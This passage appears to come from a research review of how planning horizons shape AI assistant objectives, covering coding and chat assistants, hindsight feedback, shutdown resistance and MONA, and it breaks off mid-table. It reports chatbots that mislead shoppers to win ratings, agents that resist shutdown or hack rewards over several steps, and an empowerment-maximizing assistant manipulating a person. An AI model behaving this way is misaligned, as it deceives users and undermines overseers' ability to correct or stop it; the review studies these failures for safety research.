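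They also assume a finite world in which no state ever recurs, so that the assistant can calculate everything by working backwards from the end. Their button example breaks this assumption, since a paused assistant can become active again. When states can recur, the equations may have more than one solution, as Heitzig and Potham found in 2025 for a world with only two states.

Finite worlds create another problem if some futures end sooner than others, because every further moment adds a penalty, even when people have plenty of power. With γ_r = 0.99, a person with a steady one bit of power accumulates a penalty of 4.8 over ten steps and 31.7 over a hundred. The objective scores the ten-step world higher because, under the disempowerment-focus axiom, the end of the world counts the same as a future of unlimited power. The bonus in Lunar Lander had the opposite effect, rewarding a copilot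 for prolonging the game. Designers can avoid the problem by making all futures equally long, or by letting final states such as destruction continue indefinitely, as in the button example.

The experimental evidence is limited to one small gridworld from the 2025 paper. A locked door separated a simulated person from a goal that the assistant didn't know. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Both discounts were 0.99 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what either contributed or whether separating them helped. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for larger worlds and further experiments to a companion paper.

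## Stopping at the human's next decision: a coding assistant

The objectives described so far measure the future in steps, using either a fixed count or a discount. An assistant's horizon can also end at an event, such as the person's next decision. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants this way, using a method they called Empower.

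The assistant is a language model, which produces text one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. As a programmer types, it suggests the next piece of code, which the programmer accepts or rejects. With existing tools, programmers often accept a long block and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. An assistant trained with Empower should write the predictable code and stop where the next piece depends on the programmer's intentions.

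### Choosing where to stop

The training data consists of finished programs. The trainer cuts each program at a random point, treats the text before the cut as what the programmer has typed so far, and trains the assistant to produce the text that comes next. To decide how much of that text to use, a language model acting as predictor gives each following token a probability, p₁, p₂ and so on. The training example is the longest stretch of i tokens for which

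−log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pᵢ) < η

The left side is the total surprise of the stretch in bits, and η is a threshold the designer sets. Equivalently, the predictor must give the whole stretch a probability above 2^−η. The choice doesn't depend on a clock or a discount.

For example, a programmer has typed `for i in`, and the finished program continues like this:

| Next token | Probability | Probability of whole stretch | Total surprise (bits) |
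|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `n` | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| `):` | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| new line and indent | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| `if` | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.78 |
| `nums` | 0.60 | 0.17 | 2.52 |
| `[i]` | 0.90 | 0.16 | 2.67 |
| `==` | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4.41 |

With η = 0.32, the stretch must have a probability above 0.80, so the example ends after the new line and the programmer decides what the loop does. With η = 4, it must have a probability above only 1/16, so the example also includes `if nums[i]` and ends before the comparison. Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 with simulated programmers and η = 4 with real ones.

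The threshold limits the total surprise across a stretch of tokens, so it doesn't detect decisions directly. With η = 0.32, one token with a probability below 0.8 reaches the threshold, but so do 23 tokens in a row with a probability of 0.99 each, even if none of them involves a real decision. With η = 4, a stretch can include three even choices between two options. "The next decision" therefore describes the strict threshold better than the loose one.

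### The link to empowerment

The justification for the rule uses effective empowerment, here the information that the programmer's next token A carries about the future text S. This can't exceed the entropy of the token:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A)

Predictable text has low entropy and therefore little influence, so the programmer gives up little by letting the assistant write it. But a token can be hard to predict and still make no difference to the rest of the program. So the argument suggests that the assistant takes over little of the programmer's influence, but it doesn't show that the programmer will have much influence where the assistant stops.

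Ellis and colleagues describe their measure as the one from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* with γ = 0. The return discount is effectively zero because each training example credits a single suggestion but not its effect on later choices. The look-ahead discount hardly matters because programs in their model only grow. Each token stays in the text, so its influence on the full text equals its entropy, however many steps later it is measured. This simplifies the calculation, but it also makes a choice between `x += 1` and `x = x + 1` count as much as an equally uncertain choice between two algorithms. Leaving the token out of the future text would fix this, but its entropy would then be only a loose upper limit on its influence.

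The method also assumes that the predictor's probabilities match the programmer's, and that the surprise of one token is an adequate estimate of entropy. Entropy averages the surprise over every token that could come next, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this average to find decision points in a model's own reasoning. Empower uses only the surprise of the token the programmer wrote, which Ellis and colleagues call a rough approximation.

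The difference between entropy and surprise matters when one option is common but not universal. Say a program has to save its results, and the predictor assigns 85% probability to the JSON file format and 15% to CSV. The entropy is 0.61 bits, so a rule based on entropy would stop here at η = 0.32. But if the programmer in the training data wrote JSON, the surprise is only 0.23 bits, and the example can continue past the choice. If the predictor is right, this happens in 85% of such programs. The trained assistant will probably suggest JSON most of the time, including to people who want CSV.

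Some evidence suggests that high entropy marks real decisions, but it comes from models solving problems. *IIB-LPO* (2026) compared ways of continuing a model's reasoning from different points and found that the choice of method mattered much more where entropy was high. Whether this holds for people writing code is an open question.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on one attempted solution to each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote these solutions, which served as the "human" text. The predictor was the assistant's own model before training, and it received the code but not the problem.

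The same Gemma model then acted as the programmer on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming challenges. It could accept or reject each suggestion and add up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer, using training solutions from that model. They compared Empower with assistants trained further on the next 10 or 20 tokens, regardless of content, and with assistants given no further training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with standard errors of about one to two percentage points.

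| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | Untrained, limit of 10 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma | Qwen 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma | Qwen 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
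| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Empower came first in every row, though its lead over the untrained Qwen 8B with a ten-token limit was within the margin of error. The comparison with the fine-tuned assistants is the most direct test of stopping at an event against stopping after a set number of steps, because Empower and these assistants learned from the same programs. With the Llama programmer, an assistant fine-tuned on stretches of random length, from 1 to 30 tokens, solved 11.2% to 15.6% of the problems, so varying the length does not by itself explain Empower's advantage.

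The abstract gives an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results show smaller average gains over the 20-token baseline, 117% with the Gemma programmer and 98% with the Llama programmer. Only the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer comes close, at 191%. That baseline was also weak, since it solved 9.7% of the problems while the same assistant without training solved 17.0%. The gain over the best alternative in each row ranges from 10% to 151%. The abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* no longer includes the 192% figure.

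Fine-tuning on unpredictable code may have taught the baselines to guess, while Empower's examples contained mostly text that the model already found likely. Part of Empower's gain could therefore come from avoiding harmful training examples rather than from stopping at the right moment. The simulation also gave cautious assistants an advantage, because the simulated programmer couldn't change earlier code, so any bad suggestion it accepted stayed in the program. Ellis and colleagues report no score for the simulated programmers working alone, so it isn't clear whether Empower helped them or only did less harm than the alternatives.

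A discount does appear in one of the scores. The discounted pass rate gives a correct program a value of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and an incorrect one zero. A programmer who reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200 gets 0.82 for a correct program. This discount measures effort instead of time, with a token written costing as much as five read. Empower had the highest score on this measure in all six combinations too. It did not always have the highest acceptance rate: the Llama programmer accepted suggestions from the untrained assistants with a ten-token limit more often.

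### The user study

Eighteen people then tried two assistants, both based on Llama 8B. One used Empower with η = 4, and the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. These versions were chosen based on a pilot study. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, which were to simulate a player on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual keys. They spent up to 25 minutes on it alone and then up to 15 minutes with each assistant. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

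| Measure | Empower | Untrained, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

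For such a small study, the preference for Empower is reasonably strong evidence. It corresponds to 14 people out of 18, and the reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test (a two-sided test gives 0.03). The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but it made 38% fewer suggestions. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with 21 for the untrained assistant. In return, people had much less to read, roughly 9,000 characters of suggestions instead of 27,000. The reported p-value for acceptance, 0.0002, is about what one gets by treating all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent, but they came from only 18 people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. People may have deleted fewer characters partly because the suggestions were shorter.

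This study can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of fine-tuning, because the other assistant had no such training. Ellis and colleagues did not report whether participants finished sooner or wrote better programs, and they did not test for any effect on participants' skills. Participants had already worked on the problem alone, so they may have had a clear idea of what to write and less use for an assistant that proposed a solution. In the published example sessions, the assistant without fine-tuning often guessed wrongly what the user was trying to do.

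### What an event-based horizon misses

A step count fixes the length of a suggestion regardless of where the programmer's next decision falls. In the loop example, a ten-token suggestion would include the condition inside the loop, which the programmer may want to decide. In a long list of standard imports, it would stop before there was anything to decide. A predictability threshold adapts to both cases, which is useful in programming because the gap between two decisions may be anywhere from three tokens to three hundred.

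But a choice's predictability is a poor guide to how much it will matter later. The usual choice between JSON and CSV carries only 0.23 bits, even if hundreds of files and several other programs will eventually depend on it. With η = 0.32, the assistant may make that choice itself while writing a routine passage. It will stop for a variable name with ten equally good options, which carries 3.3 bits, although the programmer could rename the variable in seconds.

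*Beyond Truncation* (2026) found the same limitation in a rule for ending a language model's answers early. After a minimum length of roughly 380 to 400 tokens, the program stops at the first point where entropy exceeds about 0.8 bits, regardless of the answer's content. The rule combines a step count with an event, but it still doesn't check whether the omitted text is important.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, criticize empowerment objectives more generally. In one example, an assistant can either give a person control over seven switches that don't matter for any goal or let them reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give 9 bits of empowerment and the goals only 3.7, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the switches and leaves the person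 unable to reach any goal. Empower is less vulnerable to this failure because it copies finished programs and has no incentive to create pointless choices. But its stopping rule still counts pointless and important choices the same way.

A longer look-ahead alone would not protect the file format. A choice that goes the same way 85% of the time can never count for more than 0.61 bits of effective empowerment, however long its effects last. A designer could set a stricter threshold for choices that are hard to reverse. But someone would have to estimate how hard they are to reverse, which again requires deciding how far ahead to look.

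The horizon also depends on the predictor's ability and the information it is given. If its input included the problem as well as the code, it could predict more of the solution, and the training examples would get longer. A more capable predictor, or one with information about a particular programmer's habits, would have the same effect. A perfect predictor would give every token a probability of one, and the rule would never stop before the end of the program. Replacing the predictor can therefore lengthen the horizon even if η stays the same, much as changing the length of a step changes how far ahead a discount factor reaches.

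This matters more for the extension Ellis and colleagues propose, in which an assistant takes predictable actions automatically. A programmer can reject a suggested file format before it enters the program. But if the assistant chooses the format without asking, the programmer may not find out until another program fails to read the files.

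## One reply, several turns, or the outcome: conversational assistants

A coding assistant that stops early leaves the next decision to the programmer. A chat assistant can also ask what the person wants. Whether it has a reason to ask depends on how far the training objective extends beyond its reply.

Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same message, a model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training favours replies with high predicted scores. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now add other kinds of training data, but human feedback still plays a central role. In the usual version, each reply gets its own score, which amounts to a return discount of zero per turn. But the person's task usually takes several turns, and its results may arrive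 after the conversation has ended.

### When asking is better than guessing

Suppose someone asks for a wedding speech without saying whether it should be funny or serious, and both are equally likely. The right speech is worth 1. The assistant can write one immediately and be right half the time, or ask first and write the right one in its next reply. If only the first reply counts, writing immediately is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.

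Counting later turns isn't enough by itself to make asking better than guessing. If correcting a wrong draft is as easy as answering a question, guessing is at least as good for any discount, because half the time the right speech arrives a turn earlier. Asking can be better only if correcting a wrong draft loses more value than answering a question. Suppose reading and correcting a wrong draft uses up 0.3 of the speech's value, and answering a question uses up 0.05. With a return discount of γ per turn, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.35γ and asking is worth 0.95γ, so the assistant should ask if γ is above about 0.83. The case for asking is stronger if the person might not notice a mistake in the draft, because they won't correct a mistake they miss.

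### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by the turns that follow

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant to consider later turns. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user and the conversation continues for up to w more turns. The reply's reward is the expected value of

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity score

over these simulated continuations. The task score compares the resulting document, code or answer with a reference. The second term is a penalty for the text the user has to read and write, and the third is a rating from 0 to 1 by another language model.

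The penalty gives the assistant an incentive to ask before writing something long. For code and mathematics, Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0005, so a 1,000-token draft is penalized 0.5 and a 50-token question 0.025. But the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the untrained assistant averaged 3,400 tokens per conversation in the mathematics test.

The planning horizon here is a window of w turns. Results inside the window count in full, and later results don't count. Because the window moves forward with the conversation, an assistant could in principle keep asking questions and never answer. Two of the four trained versions have some protection against this, because the assistant being trained also wrote its own side of the simulated continuations. If it kept asking questions, the simulations would end without an answer and score badly.

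In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained assistant first asks what the user needs. Wu and colleagues scored both replies in several ways. A language model judging helpfulness rated the code higher. On the task score alone, both replies got zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With the other two terms added, the question scored slightly higher than the code. With later turns simulated, it scored much higher, especially with w = 2 or 3.

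Wu and colleagues also trained assistants to edit documents with different rewards, varying the number of later turns counted, w. The most informative comparison is with w = 0, which keeps all three terms of the reward but ignores later turns. Windows of one, two and three turns all gave better documents, less text and more interactive conversations than the immediate rewards. Longer windows generally did better, but they chose w = 2 because simulating more turns takes more computation, so their choice doesn't show that two turns is the best horizon. They tested no window longer than three turns, although their training conversations averaged about five.

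The table compares the untrained assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same model instructed to ask questions and with one of the trained versions. The task score is similarity to the target article for documents, and the percentage of problems solved for code and mathematics.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Task score | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
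| | Tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| | Interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code | Task score | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| | Tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| | Interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics | Task score | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| | Tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| | Interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that task scores improved by an average of 18.5% over the better baseline, but the absolute gains are small. The trained assistant solved 12 more of the 600 coding problems and 8 more of the 200 mathematics problems than the instructed one, and either difference could be due to chance. The large gains in interactivity are less surprising, since the training reward included a similar rating.

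The assistant also learned to ask more questions, including unnecessary ones. On a set of questions about short stories that it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the untrained model.

### Longer conversations with real people

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, in at least eight exchanges. People who used the trained assistant rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 57% rated them 9 or 10, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained assistant. They also took 10.4% less time, even though the eight-exchange minimum limited how much time anyone could save. Ratings of the untrained assistant fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the trained one rose.

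A two-turn window can therefore produce habits that help over a much longer conversation. Asking early on what the person wants helps within two turns and remains useful afterwards. The window might not teach an assistant to do things that help only at the end, such as planning a long document so that its parts fit together. The participants judged their documents as soon as they had finished, so the study doesn't show whether the documents later served their purpose.

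More recent evidence suggests that training an assistant to ask questions helps real people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants wrote their own requests and answered the assistant's questions, and training improved the final results. When people answered three to five questions, the gains were statistically significant on all four measures of quality.

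### RLHS: waiting for the outcome

A rating given at the end of a conversation can already reflect what the user expects to happen later. A shopper who gives a chatbot five stars may be predicting that they will like the television it recommended. But that prediction depends on what the chatbot told them, so training on such ratings can reward the chatbot for making a bad purchase sound good. Adding more turns wouldn't solve this if the shopper still gave the rating before seeing the television.

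*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", proposed collecting the rating after showing the evaluator what happened next. A language model simulates the person's decision and its consequences, so training the chatbot doesn't require real people to make bad purchases. The simulated consequences must not depend on the chatbot's claims, because if the simulation treated a false claim about a product as true, the chatbot would again be rewarded for making it.

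In their theory, Liang and colleagues define the person's benefit as a discounted sum of rewards after the conversation, and the evaluator sees the first N steps. As in Leike's result on effective horizons, ignoring later steps can distort a comparison between two assistants by at most the share of the weight beyond step N. With γ = 0.9, this share is 90% for N = 0, which they identify with ordinary RLHF, and 31% for N = 10. But their experiments vary neither N nor γ. The evaluator sees a single outcome, so the horizon ends at an event, much as the coding assistant's does, and we can't tell from the results how many steps would be enough.

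In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot sees each product's price and eight features, some of which the listing leaves unspecified. The customer needs one feature and has to ask about it. Buying nothing gives a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature gives −1. Otherwise, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives 1 and buying the other gives 0.77.

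When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating reached 0.97, but the average utility was −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. A chatbot trained this way told one customer that a $1,010 television had the required resolution, although the listing didn't specify its resolution.

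Training on ratings given after customers learned whether their purchase had the required feature raised average utility to 0.18 and lowered the average rating to 0.41. Utility was still 0.12 when the much smaller assistant model simulated the consequences instead of a 70-billion-parameter model. A rough simulation therefore appears to remove much of the incentive to mislead.

What the evaluator learns matters as well as when they learn it. In another case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and, not knowing about the cheaper model, would have been satisfied to learn that it had the racks. Waiting longer to evaluate the chatbot wouldn't correct this unless the evaluator also learned about the alternatives.

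Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people, half using each version. Participants chose a product, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
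| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters when a chatbot knows facts that its user doesn't. It is weaker evidence about long-term satisfaction, because participants didn't spend their own money, the experimenters assigned the requirements, and the median session lasted less than five minutes. Many outcomes, such as whether a career change was a good idea, take years to become clear and may never be as easy to judge as a missing feature.

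### What simulated users leave out

Both methods look ahead by simulating people, so they can account only for consequences that the simulation includes. In *CollabLLM*, the simulated user has a target document or problem from the start and is told to make vague requests early on. This makes it useful for the assistant to ask questions, but how much questions help real people depends on how vague their requests are. Simulating a hundred turns instead of two would still leave out effects such as the user becoming a worse writer by relying on the assistant, or deciding a week later that the essay doesn't sound like them.

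Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people. In ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model always preferred the same store as the majority. This is reassuring for simple shopping decisions, but a true agreement rate of about 75% could still produce ten matches out of ten, and using the majority hides disagreement between individuals.

The choice of simulator can affect whether training helps. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), real users compared assistants trained with different simulators, in conversations of at least five turns. The assistant trained with a learned simulator did significantly better than the original assistant, while one trained with another simulator improved only marginally. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that also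 produce the user's private evaluation of the assistant, which serves as the training reward. This reward could reflect dissatisfaction that a user doesn't express, but an evaluation made during the conversation still depends on the user's predictions of what happens afterwards.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gets its feedback from real conversations, using the person's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and repeats the request. The program calculates how likely the model is to write each token of the paragraph given the complaint, and compares that with the original probability. Training discourages the tokens that the complaint makes less likely. The method needs no simulated user, but it uses feedback from only one turn ahead and can't detect a problem that the person discovers after leaving.

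### Skills after the task is finished

Some effects of an assistant show up in the person's later work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. According to Anthropic's account of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with the library, with or without an AI assistant. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, that group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

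How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The four participants who left all the coding to it finished fastest, but they were among twelve heavy users who averaged below 40% on the quiz. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, were the second-fastest group and averaged at least 65%. Since participants chose how to use the assistant, prior ability or motivation could explain part of the difference in scores.

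A reward for finished code would favour delegation here, whether it covered one turn or ten. The length penalty in *CollabLLM* could discourage useful explanations. At λ = 0.0005, a 300-token explanation lowers the reward by 0.15 unless the penalty has already reached its maximum, while any benefit to the person's next project falls outside the window.

Shen and Tamkin's results show that an objective that ends with the task can miss a loss to the person, but they don't determine how much longer the horizon should be. That depends on how long the skill lasts and how often the person needs it. Suppose working through an error alone takes an extra 20 minutes today and saves two minutes on every later working day. Working through it is worthwhile if the return discount is above about 0.91 per working day, which corresponds to a mean horizon of 11 days. The quiz came minutes after the tasks,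 so the study can't supply these numbers. It also doesn't show whether the programmers would have wanted to spend time learning the library.

### Regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm to users' judgment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. By this definition, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars may be just as able to live by their values.

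A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or writing every message in someone's relationship. A language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings, a loose standard for such a short scale.

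Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, more than any other kind of severe potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1% of those about software.

Some of these patterns develop over far more turns than the training methods above consider. In one group of conversations, people asked for romantic messages over 50 to more than 100 exchanges, sent them nearly word for word and came back for the next one. Most of the conversations that could have distorted people's beliefs became more extreme as they went on. A reply that looks harmless alone, or with two turns of context, can contribute to this. But when people outsourced moral judgments or actions, the pattern was usually stable, so considering more turns might help less.

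People also approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment at a higher rate than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences may conflict with long-term empowerment, but they allow that people may genuinely want to defer to an assistant. The study didn't follow the same people over time, so we can't tell from the approval rates whether people who liked these conversations later regretted them.

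A few transcripts showed signs of actual regret. Some people sent messages the assistant had written, then came back to say the words weren't really theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. This is probably an underestimate, since someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the assistant.

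Waiting for regret would not catch every harm, however. Evidence that people had adopted false beliefs was more common, at 0.048%, and most of these people still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. In the shopping experiment, the evaluator learned a fact that exposed the chatbot's false claim, but a person who still believes a conspiracy theory may rate the assistant highly months later. An objective based on later approval would reward the assistant in that case, and could also give it an incentive to change what the person wants.

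### Long-term outcomes as a training signal

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should track how people's behaviour changes as they use language models, and that developers should use these measurements in training. This would extend the horizon with evidence about real people, including changes that nobody thought to simulate. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who asked language models for advice daily for five days. They compared an ordinary model with two personalized ones, one that used earlier conversations and one that used survey answers.

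Turning such measurements into a reward is harder than collecting them. Someone who has five conversations a day, with ten replies each, receives 1,500 replies in a month. If their confidence in their own decisions has fallen by the end of the month, that result doesn't show which replies contributed to it, and events unrelated to the assistant may have played a part. Comparing whole versions of an assistant, as Akbulut and colleagues did, avoids having to assign credit to single replies. But each comparison needs many people and must run for as long as the effect takes to appear, so a developer would need a year to learn how an assistant affects people over a year.

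## Keeping the assistant's own horizon short as a safeguard

A longer horizon gives an assistant more reason to protect a person's lasting options, but it also makes some unwelcome plans worthwhile. Changing what a person wants, or preventing anyone from switching the assistant off, usually takes effort now and brings benefits later. An assistant that counts only immediate results has less to gain from either.

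The problem can arise even if the assistant's only objective is the person's influence. The person in the earlier example uses the left burner nine times in ten and has 0.47 bits of influence a day. If a robot kept them away from the stove for a day and talked them into varying their routine, they would then use both burners equally often and have one bit a day. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would do this if its return discount were above 0.47 per day, whether or not the person wanted to cook differently, while a myopic assistant would leave them alone.

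### Why patient agents may resist shutdown

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether it shuts down later. Patience here means a willingness to accept less success now for enough success later, and an agent "prefers" an outcome if it acts as though it did. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
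- It is indifferent between two courses of events that bring the same success at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- For any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This is called completeness.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

For example, an agent that discovers facts expects to find 10 in the first step and 10 in the second, unless someone presses its shutdown button in between. If its discount factor is above 0.5, it would rather find 5 and then 20 than 10 and then 10, and it would rather find 10 and then 10 than 15 and then 0. By completeness, at least one of the following is true:

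- It likes continuing at least as much as shutting down after the first 10 facts. By transitivity, it then prefers 5 and 20 to shutting down after 10, so it would give up five facts to prevent shutdown.
- It likes shutting down after the first 10 facts at least as much as continuing. It then prefers shutting down after 10 to finding 15 and then 0, so it would give up five facts to cause shutdown.

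If the agent could find ten facts in the second step, the argument works for any sacrifice below 10γ facts, so a more patient agent will sacrifice more. Thornley gives the example of an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 now, which seems a low standard for a useful agent. Under geometric discounting, an agent meets this standard if its γ is above 0.495, and it would then give up the 50 facts to delay its shutdown by a step and find the 101.

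An agent may give up much more to prevent shutdown if shutdown would end a long stream of rewards. If it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs, preventing an otherwise certain shutdown t steps from now is worth γᵗ/(1−γ).

| Discount factor γ | Most it would pay now to prevent shutdown at the next step | Most it would pay now to prevent shutdown in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
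| 0.5 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 905 |

If interfering lowered the chance of shutdown by only ten percentage points, the agent would give up a tenth as much to do it. It doesn't need a special desire to survive, because it can't find facts once it has shut down. An assistant that cares only about a person's power can have the same reason to stay on. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a longer return horizon made the assistant less willing to leave a destroy button enabled.

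Thornley considers training agents to be impatient by giving less reward for later results. He calls this promising but doubts that it is enough, because impatience also makes an agent less useful. It would work only if people could ensure that tampering with the shutdown button meant sacrificing more than the agent was willing to give up. Training an agent to dislike tampering may not be enough either, since the dislike might cover only the methods that came up in training, or give way when the agent has a great deal to gain. In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, he instead proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Trainers would reward agents for choosing randomly between trajectories of different lengths, so that they have no preference about when shutdown comes.

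### How strong the case for concern is

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that arguments of this kind support a fear of catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these could outweigh its reasons to keep running. He compares this with a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. In Thornley's framework, an agent like the dog would care whether it had defied a request, and the second assumption rules out such a concern. The disagreement is then about whether training can make such obedience general and strong enough. Thorstad also objects that the technical solutions proposed so far make agents perform worse.

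Experiments have not yet settled this. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown and answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced that rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so confusion about the instructions may explain much of it. Neither experiment varied the models' patience, so neither tests Thornley's result.

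### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Thornley expects an agent with no patience at all to be of little use. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by having an overseer supply the foresight. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want by taking at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone.

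Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Training maximizes this sum at each step separately, which is equivalent to a return discount of zero. If a robot starts clearing a worktop, for example, the overseer can approve in the first minute because they expect it to help. What actually happens ten minutes later doesn't affect the reward for that minute.

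An agent trained this way gets no credit for setting up a trick that succeeds in a later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an idealized agent of this kind has an incentive to control the state and rewards of the present step but not those of later steps. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now.

They compared the two methods on three tasks designed to tempt an agent to cheat.

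| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
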